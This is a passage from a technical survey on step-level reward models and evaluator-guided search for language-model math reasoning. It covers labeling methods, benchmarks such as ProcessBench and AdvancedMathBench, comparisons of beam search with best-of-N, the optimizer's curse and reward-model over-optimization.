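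Because labeling is expensive, the researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current evaluator. Each of these solutions must contain at least one step that the evaluator scored wrongly. In smaller experiments, a similar selection method needed about 2.6 times less data than random selection.

The process reward model solved 78.2 percent of 500 MATH problems by picking the best of many sampled solutions, clearly outperforming the outcome reward model. On 234 newer exam and competition questions, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome model and 61.3 percent for majority voting.

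The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison at a smaller scale. They used their large process reward model instead of humans to label solutions, then trained small evaluators on the same solutions, changing only the type of label. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. All of these experiments used the models to choose among finished solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about guiding a tree search.

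### Labels from rollouts

Rollouts can replace human labelers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution several times from that point and compared the answers with the known one. They turned the results into a label in two ways:

- A hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.
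- A soft label is the share of completions that reach it.

A soft label estimates a state's success rate. A hard label is closer to showing whether the state is solvable, but its meaning changes with the number of completions, because with enough of them almost every step gets a label of 1. If a state has success rate v, the chance that at least one of N completions succeeds is 1 − (1 − v)^N. For v = 0.05, that chance is 19 percent with 4 completions, 34 percent with 8 and 96 percent with 64.

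*Math-Shepherd* reports this effect in a comparison of its labels with 160 hand-labeled steps. Hard labels matched the hand labels 86 percent of the time when based on four completions, but less often when based on more. Soft labels came closer to the hand labels as the number of completions rose, although evaluators trained on either kind performed about equally well. The labels also depended on the model that wrote the completions, and were much worse when that model had not been trained on the problems it was helping to label.

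The method worked well for choosing among finished solutions. When choosing from 256 solutions per problem by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the resulting evaluator reached 44.5 percent accuracy on 500 MATH problems, against 40.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 39.4 percent for majority voting. It also beat an evaluator trained on PRM800K. The researchers attribute this to having four times as much data and to differences between PRM800K's GPT-4 solutions and those of the open models they tested.

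Rollouts need no labelers, but they use a lot of compute. For a solution of ten steps with 50 tokens each, running eight completions from every step generates about 18,000 tokens to label a 500-token solution. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a method called OmegaPRM reduces this by using binary search to find the first wrong step. It runs completions from the middle of the solution, searches the second half if any succeed and the first half if none do, and repeats. For ten steps, it runs completions from about four states instead of ten.

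### How unsure a small number of rollouts leaves the ranking

Because rollouts are expensive, labels usually rest on only a few of them. Suppose 3 of 10 rollouts from state A reach the right answer, and 1 of 10 from state B. The estimated success rates are 0.3 and 0.1, a difference of 0.20. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.3 · 0.7 / 10 + 0.1 · 0.9 / 10) = √0.03 ≈ 0.17

The difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so B could easily be the better state. Even if the true rates were exactly 0.3 and 0.1, ten rollouts from each state would put B ahead about 7 percent of the time and produce a tie about 12 percent of the time. With 30 rollouts from each state, the difference would be twice its standard error. Separating 0.30 from 0.25 equally well would take about 640 rollouts from each state.

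A trained evaluator can be more accurate than its labels. It learns from many similar states, and random errors in their labels partly cancel out. It can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains an evaluator to output an expected score μ and a second number, κ, which is larger when the estimate is more reliable. In one of its tests, it ranks steps by

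μ − 0.5 · √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A step with μ = 0.70 and κ = 2 gets 0.57, while one with μ = 0.65 and κ = 50 gets 0.62, so the second ranks higher despite its lower expected score.

### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

More rollouts reduce random error, but they don't help when the label measures the wrong thing. In the fraction example, nearly every completion from the invalid step gives the correct answer, 1/4, so a rollout label marks the step as good. The same can happen if a completion corrects a mistake without mentioning it, if two mistakes cancel out, or if the model guesses correctly. An evaluator that learns to score digit canceling highly will mislead the search on 26/63, where canceling the 6s gives the wrong answer, 2/3.

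A correct step can also get too low a score if the model is too weak to finish the problem from there. *SCAN*, a study of noise in rollout labels, found both overestimates and underestimates of step correctness.

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how much this matters. They trained evaluators from a 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources, then tested them using best-of-N with eight solutions and ProcessBench. *PROCESSBENCH*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, describes the second test, which contains 3,400 worked solutions, mostly to competition and Olympiad problems. For each solution, the evaluator has to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the test is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. An evaluator that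 accepts everything has an F1 score of 0 because it gets none of the flawed solutions right.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

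Human labels worked best for finding errors, although there were far fewer of them. In best-of-8, the label sources scored within 1.6 points of each other, and all four evaluators did slightly worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2 percent. An evaluator's success at picking right answers is therefore a poor guide to its ability to find wrong steps.

The difference was largest on OlympiadBench, the second hardest of the four problem sets in ProcessBench. The evaluator trained on Zhang and colleagues' own rollouts found the first error in 13 percent of flawed solutions, compared with 36 percent for the one trained on human labels. It also accepted 41 percent of the correct solutions, compared with 87 percent. One would expect this if the model often failed to complete hard problems from correct steps. On GSM8K, where the problems are easy, rollout labels gave a higher F1 than human labels,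 74.0 compared with 68.2.

Zhang and colleagues also had people check sampled solutions with right answers. Many contained wrong steps, and the share rose with problem difficulty. ProcessBench includes 521 solutions with right answers but wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues tested seven evaluators from other groups on these solutions, and none found more than 28 percent of the errors on average across the problem sets.

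To fix this, they kept a training example only when the rollouts and a language model acting as judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60 percent of the data. The evaluator trained on the rest found errors much better than one trained on rollouts alone, and about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team's released models scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion) on ProcessBench.

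They also tested how many of the eight completions should succeed for a step to count as correct. Requiring one worked best, and results got worse as they raised the threshold. After filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, probably because a correct step on a hard problem can have a low success rate. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels on the grounds that they preserve information about uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues' result supports hard labels for detecting errors but doesn't show which kind is better for deciding where to search next.

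### Evaluators that learn from their own searches

A tree search also produces data from which an evaluator can learn. The usual loop, adapted from AlphaZero, goes like this:

1. Run tree searches on problems with known answers, using the current policy and evaluator.
2. Check the final answers and pass the results back up each tree.
3. Train the policy on successful paths and the evaluator on the values of the states.
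4. Repeat with the new models.

*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) gets its step-level training data from searches of this kind. It needs problems with known answers but no step labels, and it reports results as good as or better than those of systems that use high-quality labels. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Guan and colleagues' rStar-Math repeated this cycle of search and training four times on 747,000 problems and improved both the policy and the process reward model.

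The values in such a tree measure how well the search does from a state, which can be much better than how the policy does in a single attempt. The evaluator also trains on the kinds of states that later searches will reach. But its scores influence its own training data. If it scores a good step too low, the search visits that step less often and collects less evidence that could correct the score. Checking final answers helps only on paths that the search completes.

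### The policy as its own judge

Some systems have no separate evaluator. In *Tree of Thoughts*, GPT-4 rated the states it had proposed. Wei and colleagues describe other examples, including RAP, in which one language model predicts both the next state and its reward. This avoids the need to collect labels and maintain a second model. However, the model's judgments may share the errors of its proposals, since whatever led it to write a false step may also lead it to accept that step.

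*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of 300 research-level proof tasks in theoretical computer science, provides some evidence for this. It reports that a model judges its own proofs poorly but another model's proofs competently. Its selection method therefore asks a second model for eight critiques of the first model's proof, and submits the second model's own proof if at most half of the critiques accept the first model's proof. This solved 213 tasks, while always choosing the better of the two proofs would have solved 217.

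A language model's own judgments can also be used to train a dedicated evaluator. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does this without step labels or known answers. Judging reasoning during a search then takes less compute, but the evaluator has no outside source of corrections.

### How accurate step evaluators are in 2026

Small, dedicated evaluators have improved slowly on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that one of the Qwen team's evaluators from January 2025 was still the strongest overall in its comparison, and attributes this to the evaluator's large amount of step-level training data. Evaluators trained on rollout labels still score poorly on ProcessBench; one in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) had an average F1 of 27.7.

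Large reasoning models do better as judges. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, scored 87.9 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, almost ten points above their best evaluator. But a reasoning model writes a long text for each judgment, which takes a lot of computation when a search has to score hundreds of states.

Other benchmarks cover more kinds of error and material. PRMBench tests for every wrong step in a solution, not just the first (*GPRM*, 2026). VisualProcessBench tests reasoning about images and has 26,950 human-annotated step labels (*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, 2026).

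*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. Experts with doctoral-level training examined 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems. They read each proof to the end, because the first error is often an easily repaired slip, and marked the fatal errors. Models then had to judge whether each proof was valid and explain why. The table gives results for four of the eleven models and settings.

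| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1, verdict only | F1, reasons also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Even the best models accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs, and they sometimes rejected an invalid proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 seldom made errors of reasoning or structure in its own proofs but often missed such errors when judging. The proofs were harder to judge than a random sample because Kong and colleagues had removed those on which an automatic judge gave consistent verdicts. They ran these tests by July 2026, and newer models have appeared since.

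Kong and colleagues improved proof checking by training a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. They accepted a proof only if eight independent checks all approved it. With this rule, the model reached an F1 of 82.1 for the verdict alone on 94 proofs kept out of the training data, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Requiring eight approvals instead of one raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77 to 85 percent and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81 to 79 percent.

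These figures don't directly apply to a search over unfinished reasoning, because the judges in Kong and colleagues' tests saw complete proofs, and evaluators tend to become less reliable further from the final answer. ProcessBench and *AdvancedMathBench* also measure correctness, not the policy's success rate. An evaluator that scores high on either can recognize mistakes, but it may not be able to tell which of two correct beginnings the policy is more likely to finish.

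## When the evaluator discards the correct path

When the evaluator scores a good state too low, beam search discards it and loses every solution that could have followed from it. Best-of-N runs this risk only once, when it chooses among complete solutions at the end.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) treats the two methods as members of one family. If a beam search samples only one continuation from each path, it never has to drop a path and becomes best-of-N. If it keeps only one path at each step, it becomes a greedy search and drops all the alternatives.

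### How small errors add up

Suppose a correct solution takes ten steps, and the correct path has a 0.95 chance of surviving the selection at each step. If the selections are independent, the path survives all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the search discards it about 40% of the time.

| Chance of surviving one selection | 3 selections | 10 selections | 30 selections |
|---|---|---|---|
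| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Now suppose the policy writes 32 complete solutions without guidance, and each has only a 0.05 chance of being correct. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95³², or about 0.81. A greedy search that samples 32 candidates at each of ten steps can write about the same amount of text.

However, the 0.81 is coverage, and someone or something still has to recognize the correct solution. On average, only 1.6 of the 32 solutions are correct, so a majority vote will often miss them. An exact checker would find them every time. An evaluator that picks a correct solution 70 percent of the time when there is one would lower the success rate to 0.56, slightly below the 0.60 of the guided search. It would have to pick correctly about 74 percent of the time to match the guided search.

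These figures assume independence, which real systems may not have. If the evaluator's errors have a single cause, such as always underrating one method of solution, a correct path tends to be discarded at the first selection or kept through all of them. In the extreme case, the chance of losing it over ten steps is 5 percent instead of 40. Repeated sampling can do worse than the formula suggests, as it did on the Game of 24, where the chances of success varied greatly between puzzles.

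### A lead that disappears as the search grows

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared guided search with repeated sampling at different sizes. They trained two open 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to solve problems from GSM8K and MATH. They then ran beam searches with two kinds of evaluator, one trained on final outcomes to predict success and the other trained on the Math-Shepherd step labels.

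On GSM8K, search with the step-trained evaluator led repeated sampling in coverage by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one finished solution. With 16 solutions, search had fallen behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points.

The pattern was stronger on MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. The table shows DeepSeekMath's coverage with guided search minus its coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage points. For the last row, Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of the training data, so those problems were harder than any the models had learned from.

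| MATH problems | Outcome-trained evaluator, 1 solution | Outcome-trained evaluator, 32 solutions | Step-trained evaluator, 1 solution | Step-trained evaluator, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

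The comparison favors guided search because it counts finished solutions, not the text generated to reach them. The search sampled eight candidates for every path it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling for the same number of solutions. Part of its lead at one solution therefore comes from using more compute, and at equal compute its deficit at 32 solutions would probably have been larger.

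However, coverage is the measure most favorable to repeated sampling. As Yu and colleagues point out, coverage equals accuracy only where something can reliably identify the correct solution, as in automatic theorem proving. Elsewhere accuracy can be lower, and the experiment did not measure it.

To find out why the searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined those that used the outcome-trained evaluator and kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They had the policy complete every candidate 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called a candidate valid if any completion reached the right answer. They blamed generation if some step had no valid candidates, and selection if a step had valid candidates but the search kept none. Selection accounted for 77 to 89 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the problem set.

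"Valid" is a lenient label for the same reasons as the hard labels in the previous section, so some of the lost states were unlikely to lead to a solution. But the search kept eight others instead, and no completion from any of them succeeded.

Selection failed most often where few candidates were valid, partly because of chance. If 16 of 64 candidates are valid, even a random choice of eight will include at least one of them 91 percent of the time. If only one is valid, a random choice of eight will include it 12.5 percent of the time, so the result depends almost entirely on the evaluator. Hard problems, for which people most want a search, tend to have few valid candidates.

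Sampling more candidates did not solve this. Yu and colleagues tried up to 256 candidates for the first step. The share of problems with at least one valid candidate rose, but the share in which the evaluator kept a valid one rose only slightly, leveled off or fell.

The program kept a valid state more often when it relied less on the scores, drawing the surviving states at random with better odds for higher scores. For DeepSeekMath, the improvement was about 2 points on GSM8K and 5 to 12 points on the two sets of unfamiliar problems. Yu and colleagues also tried completing each candidate once and having the same evaluator score the finished solution instead of the unfinished one. This improved selection by 2 to 6 points but required a full completion for every candidate.

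### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In an earlier experiment, Chen, White and colleagues varied the evaluator's accuracy directly (*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, 2024). They used CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, to write database queries and Python programs for grade-school math problems. They simulated an evaluator by comparing each program's result with the correct one. This evaluator returned the true score s with a fixed probability, such as 0.8, and 1 − s otherwise.

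When the evaluator's accuracy was 80 percent or less, tree search did worse than choosing the best-scored of several finished programs. At 90 percent, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform that method. Even with a perfect evaluator, its advantage was statistically significant on only one of the three problem sets, a collection of database questions called Spider, where it solved 76.2 percent compared with 71.0 percent for the other method.

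A few points of accuracy can matter so much because errors add up across candidates. If one of five candidates is correct, the chance that the evaluator scores all five correctly is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, at 80 percent accuracy and 0.59 at 90 percent. A tree search repeats this kind of choice at every step, and in this experiment it tended to commit to a high-scoring partial program and hardly explore the others.

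The experiment does not show that 90 percent is a general threshold. The simulated errors were random and as large as possible, so a perfect program could score 0. Real evaluators make smaller errors but repeat them on similar states. The critical accuracy also depends on the length of the path and on how many states the search keeps.

Chen and colleagues tested real evaluators too. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, scored the correct program above a wrong one in 94 percent of pairs on the math problems, but in only about 76 percent on the database questions. The full tests used cheaper evaluators, and tree search did not significantly beat choosing among finished programs with any of them. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it scored each state by completing programs from it.

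In 35 of 61 problems on which the simpler method succeeded and tree search failed, the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search stopped before it found a correct program, which a better evaluator alone might not have prevented.

### Scores become less reliable far from the answer

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) made the broadest of the three comparisons, with 23 problem sets ranging from grade-school arithmetic to competition math. They used a math model and a process reward model from the Qwen team, each with 7 billion parameters. For best-of-N, they sampled eight solutions and returned the one whose last step scored highest.

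| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search, two versions | 71.8% and 71.9% | 202 and 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |
| Coverage of the eight solutions | 79.8% | 82 million |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. The study therefore found no benefit from generating 2.5 to 11 times as much text, but it did not show that beam search or Monte Carlo tree search is worse than best-of-8. Greedy best-first search was clearly worse, and it reached a final answer only about half the time.

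The average for Monte Carlo tree search also depends heavily on one problem set. On multiple-choice science questions from a test called MMLU, it scored 31.7 percent, compared with 74.0 for best-of-8. Without that set, it would average 73.0 percent and best-of-8 would average 72.6. It did best on two sets of 30 competition problems each, solving three more than best-of-8 on each set. It is unknown whether best-of-N would have matched this with 11 times as many solutions.

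Coverage was 7 points higher than best-of-8 accuracy, so for many problems the policy had written a correct solution that the evaluator did not choose. The evaluator's scores were even less informative for unfinished solutions. The correlation between a state's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Some of this decline is unavoidable. If the policy succeeds half the time from a given state, even a perfect estimate of 0.5 cannot predict how a particular attempt will end. A weaker correlation early on therefore does not prove that the evaluator is bad, but it does mean early selections rest on weaker evidence.

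The differences between the searches suggest that the evaluator was also at fault. A greedy search, which trusts the scores at every step, was significantly worse than best-of-8. When Cinquin and colleagues raised the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20, the greedy search generated more than three times as much text, but its accuracy went from 71.6 to 71.2 percent. The search with the best average rank was a version of Monte Carlo tree search that used only the scores of finished solutions.

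### Searches that win with a similar budget

In other studies, guided search did better. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 120 problems from high-school competitions. Every method had a budget of about 256 complete solutions. Majority voting solved 39.7 percent of the problems, and a vote weighted by the evaluator's score for each solution solved 43.2 percent. Guided search with the same evaluator, followed by a weighted vote, solved 45.7 percent.

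The evaluator added little computation because the search called it only at the end of each block of 4,096 tokens. The finished solutions were also about 12 percent shorter than the model's usual ones. A lead of 2.5 points amounts to three problems out of 120, which is modest given the variation between runs. But when Wang and colleagues ran the same search with randomly chosen blocks, it did worse at every budget they tried, so the evaluator's scores contributed something beyond the branching itself.

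This search differed from the unsuccessful ones in ways that, by the survival arithmetic, should have made it less likely to discard a correct path. Its solutions averaged about 11,000 tokens, or roughly three blocks, so a correct path had to survive about three selections instead of ten or more. The search kept half of the candidates at each selection, while Yu and colleagues kept one in eight. Its evaluator had also learned from 2.5 million completions written by the same model it guided.

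*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the policy and the budget roughly constant and changed what the scores measured and how the search used them. The policy was a math model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the evaluators had 7 billion. One evaluator judged whether a step was correct, and the other predicted whether the policy would reach the right answer. The table shows average results over five problem sets and the estimated compute per problem in trillions of arithmetic operations.

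| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote over 25 solutions | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Weighted vote over 25 solutions | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search on future success | 58.7% | 12,337 | 211 |
| Beam search on future success, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
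| Random acceptance using both scores, then a vote | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

Beam search guided by step correctness did worse than a single attempt, although it used more than 150 times as much compute. One reason, according to Fadeeva and colleagues, is that steps that restate the problem or list its conditions score high because they are correct, but they bring the solution no closer. Switching to predictions of future success, which don't reward such steps, raised accuracy by almost 13 points.

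The method in the last row replaces the fixed cut with a random one. The program samples a next step and accepts it with a probability equal to the product of its two scores, so a step with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 has a 54 percent chance. If the program rejects the step, it samples another, and after five rejections it chooses among the five at random, with better odds for higher scores. It builds five solutions independently and takes a majority vote. For the result in the table, the program raised the product to the tenth power, which favors high scores much more strongly but still allows lower-scoring steps to be chosen.

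This is the most favorable result for guidance in the comparison, 3.7 points above the weighted vote with about 15 percent more compute. The lead shrinks against stronger unguided baselines. A sampling method designed to produce more varied solutions, followed by a weighted vote, reached 60.6 percent, almost the same as beam search with a vote. Majority voting needs no evaluator, so it could have used about 140 solutions with the compute that the weighted vote needed for 25, but the main comparison stops at 25.

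*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* also shows how much the baseline matters. On the hardest of its three problem sets, a search similar to A* solved 37.2 percent of the problems, while best-of-N solved 35.2 percent with slightly less compute. But best-of-N also reached 37.2 percent when Wang and colleagues took a weighted vote over its solutions instead of returning the highest-scoring one.

### When guidance helps

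Guidance works best when the evaluator has learned from problems and solutions like the ones it has to score. In the competition tests, Wang and colleagues also tried two ready-made 7-billion-parameter evaluators. Guided search with either one beat a weighted vote by only 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's long solutions were too different from the evaluators' training data.

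A stronger policy can cause the same problem. When Wang and colleagues used their own evaluator to guide a 7-billion-parameter policy, the search beat majority voting by 5.9 points, but with a 14-billion-parameter policy the lead was only 1.4 points. On one of the four competitions, the larger policy scored 59.6 percent with guided search and 67.0 percent with majority voting. They recommend training new evaluators on the output of similarly capable models.

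Beam search can lower accuracy when its step evaluator scores an unfamiliar subject. Fadeeva and colleagues used an evaluator built for mathematics. Compared with a single attempt, beam search on its scores raised accuracy on MATH from 70.6 to 77.4 percent, but lowered it from 56.0 to 44.8 percent on science questions and from 44.2 to 38.0 percent on logic puzzles. In a smaller test, larger beam searches worsened results on science questions and Olympiad problems, while beam search remained competitive on MATH.

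Guidance helps most on problems of medium difficulty. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with one finished solution, the outcome-trained evaluator added 18 to 23 points on Levels 2 to 4 of MATH, compared with 12 on Level 1 and 7 on Level 5. On easy problems, an unguided attempt often succeeds anyway. On very hard ones, there may be few good candidates to choose from, and the evaluator may underrate them.

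Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, found some evidence of such underrating. They chose MATH problems on which a model trained with reinforcement learning had failed in all 16 attempts, then had evaluators choose among 16 solutions written by the original model. Two standard types of evaluator picked a correct solution for 1.7 percent of the problems, while a random choice would have been right for 2.7 percent. An evaluator trained to add up the estimated promise of all observed continuations of a state reached 6.9 percent. The evidence is thin, since 1.7 and 6.9 percent would fit one and four correct choices out of 58 problems. The evaluators also chose among finished solutions instead of guiding a search.

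An unreliable evaluator does less harm if the search makes fewer selections, keeps more states at each selection, or chooses partly at random. Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens and found that accuracy fell when blocks were shorter than 4,096 tokens. When Fadeeva and colleagues added noise to the scores, beam search lost more accuracy on the science questions than random acceptance did. All of these measures also reduce the benefit of a good evaluator, because they use more of the computation on states with low scores.

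The choice of method also depends on the compute budget and on how solutions can be checked. When there is only enough compute for a few solutions, repeated sampling finds correct ones for few hard problems, and a reasonably accurate evaluator can make better use of the generated text. With a large budget and an exact checker, one correct sample is enough, and repeated sampling avoids the risk of discarding a correct path halfway. Without a checker, even the successful searches needed a good way to choose the final answer. In the competition tests, guided search beat a weighted vote only when it also finished with a weighted vote, and it lost this advantage when it returned the single highest-scoring solution.

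## When more search picks out the evaluator's mistakes

Evaluators also make the opposite mistake of giving bad states high scores. Sampling more solutions can make up for a correct path that the search dropped, but it also produces more wrong solutions, and some of them may score higher than any correct one. Because the search picks whatever scores highest, it tends to pick states whose scores are too high.

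### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option's estimate is usually too high, because an error in an option's favor makes it more likely to be chosen.

In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so it overestimates the option's value by 0.85. This overestimate grows with the number of options. The table shows its average size when the errors have a standard deviation of s.

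| Equally good options | Average excess of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |

This is why the largest of a hundred scores was about 0.75 in the earlier example of backing up scores, even though every true value was 0.5.

When the options are equally good, the mistake only creates a false expectation. When they differ, the errors can also lead to the wrong choice. In a correction to the paper (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the error, the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. If the spacing is three standard deviations, the best option is chosen 98 percent of the time, and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. Noise therefore matters most when a search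 compares steps of similar quality.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward the average. If the options' true values have variance V and the errors have variance E, and both are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

average + V / (V + E) · (score − average)

With an average of 0.5 and equal variances, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.7. If all the scores are equally noisy, this correction makes the winner's score more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change which state the search picks only when some scores are noisier than others. If the error variance behind the 0.9 is three times V, that score shrinks to 0.6. A rival score of 0.8 with an error variance of a third of V shrinks only to about 0.73 and wins.

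### Wrong solutions that pass the test

Now suppose the evaluator only accepts or rejects finished solutions. It accepts every correct one, but also 2 percent of the wrong ones. If 5 percent of the policy's attempts are correct, 1,000 attempts include 50 correct solutions and 950 wrong ones, of which it accepts 19. So 50 of the 69 accepted solutions, or 72 percent, are correct.

On a harder problem, only 0.1 percent of attempts might be correct. Out of 100,000 attempts, the evaluator accepts 100 correct solutions and about 2,000 wrong ones, so an accepted solution is right only about 5 percent of the time. More sampling doesn't raise that percentage. A program that keeps trying until the evaluator accepts something will need about 48 attempts on average, but the solution it accepts still has only about a 5 percent chance of being right.

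When the problems vary in difficulty, more sampling even lowers the share of accepted solutions that are right. Suppose half the problems are the easier kind and half the harder kind. With one attempt per problem, 57 percent of the accepted solutions are right. With up to 100 attempts, the program finds a solution that the evaluator accepts for nearly all the easier problems and 88 percent of the harder ones, but the share of accepted solutions that are right falls to 41 percent. The program solves more problems but also returns many more wrong solutions.

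Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write short programs for two sets of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The tasks' standard tests served as the evaluator. They then used a much larger set of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct. One incorrect program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

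Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model cannot catch up, however many times it tries. This was true of some of the models when compared with GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues then measured how many attempts were worth making if a wrong program does harm. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong but accepted one as a loss of up to 8, and no accepted program as 0. They ignored computing costs. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. At that loss, returning an accepted program has a positive expected value only if the program is right more than 80 percent of the time. Accepted programs for even the easier problem in the example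 would not meet that threshold. With smaller losses, the best number of attempts was much higher for some models, because their share of false positives rose only slowly.

### Scores that rise while the answers get worse

In the last example, more sampling did not change the quality of an accepted solution on any one problem. With a learned evaluator that scores solutions, more sampling can make the result worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this over-optimization as a regime in which raising the evaluator's score lowers the true reward. It is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

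Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define the true score. They trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, and used them to choose the best of N answers. As N grew, the true score of the chosen answer rose and then fell. The average gain R followed the formula

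R = d · (α − β · d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the policy's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each evaluator. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β. If α were four times β, for example, the gain would peak at about 150 answers. It would still be 95 percent of its maximum with 1,000 answers, but only 66 percent with 60,000. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000.

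Larger evaluators and more training data gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the evaluators did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its true score peaked at nearly the same d.

If the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the shrinkage formula above applies, and a higher score always means a higher expected true value. The decline therefore requires another kind of error, such as the evaluator rewarding a feature even when it doesn't make the answer better. Length is probably one such feature. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in training methods without a separate evaluator, and reports that smaller models give more weight to simple features such as length.

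A few extreme errors can make a larger search less reliable. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a score of 1, while all the others are scored exactly and fall below 1. The evaluator's mean squared error is only 0.0001, yet the search returns a worthless answer about 1 percent of the time with 100 samples and 63 percent of the time with 10,000.

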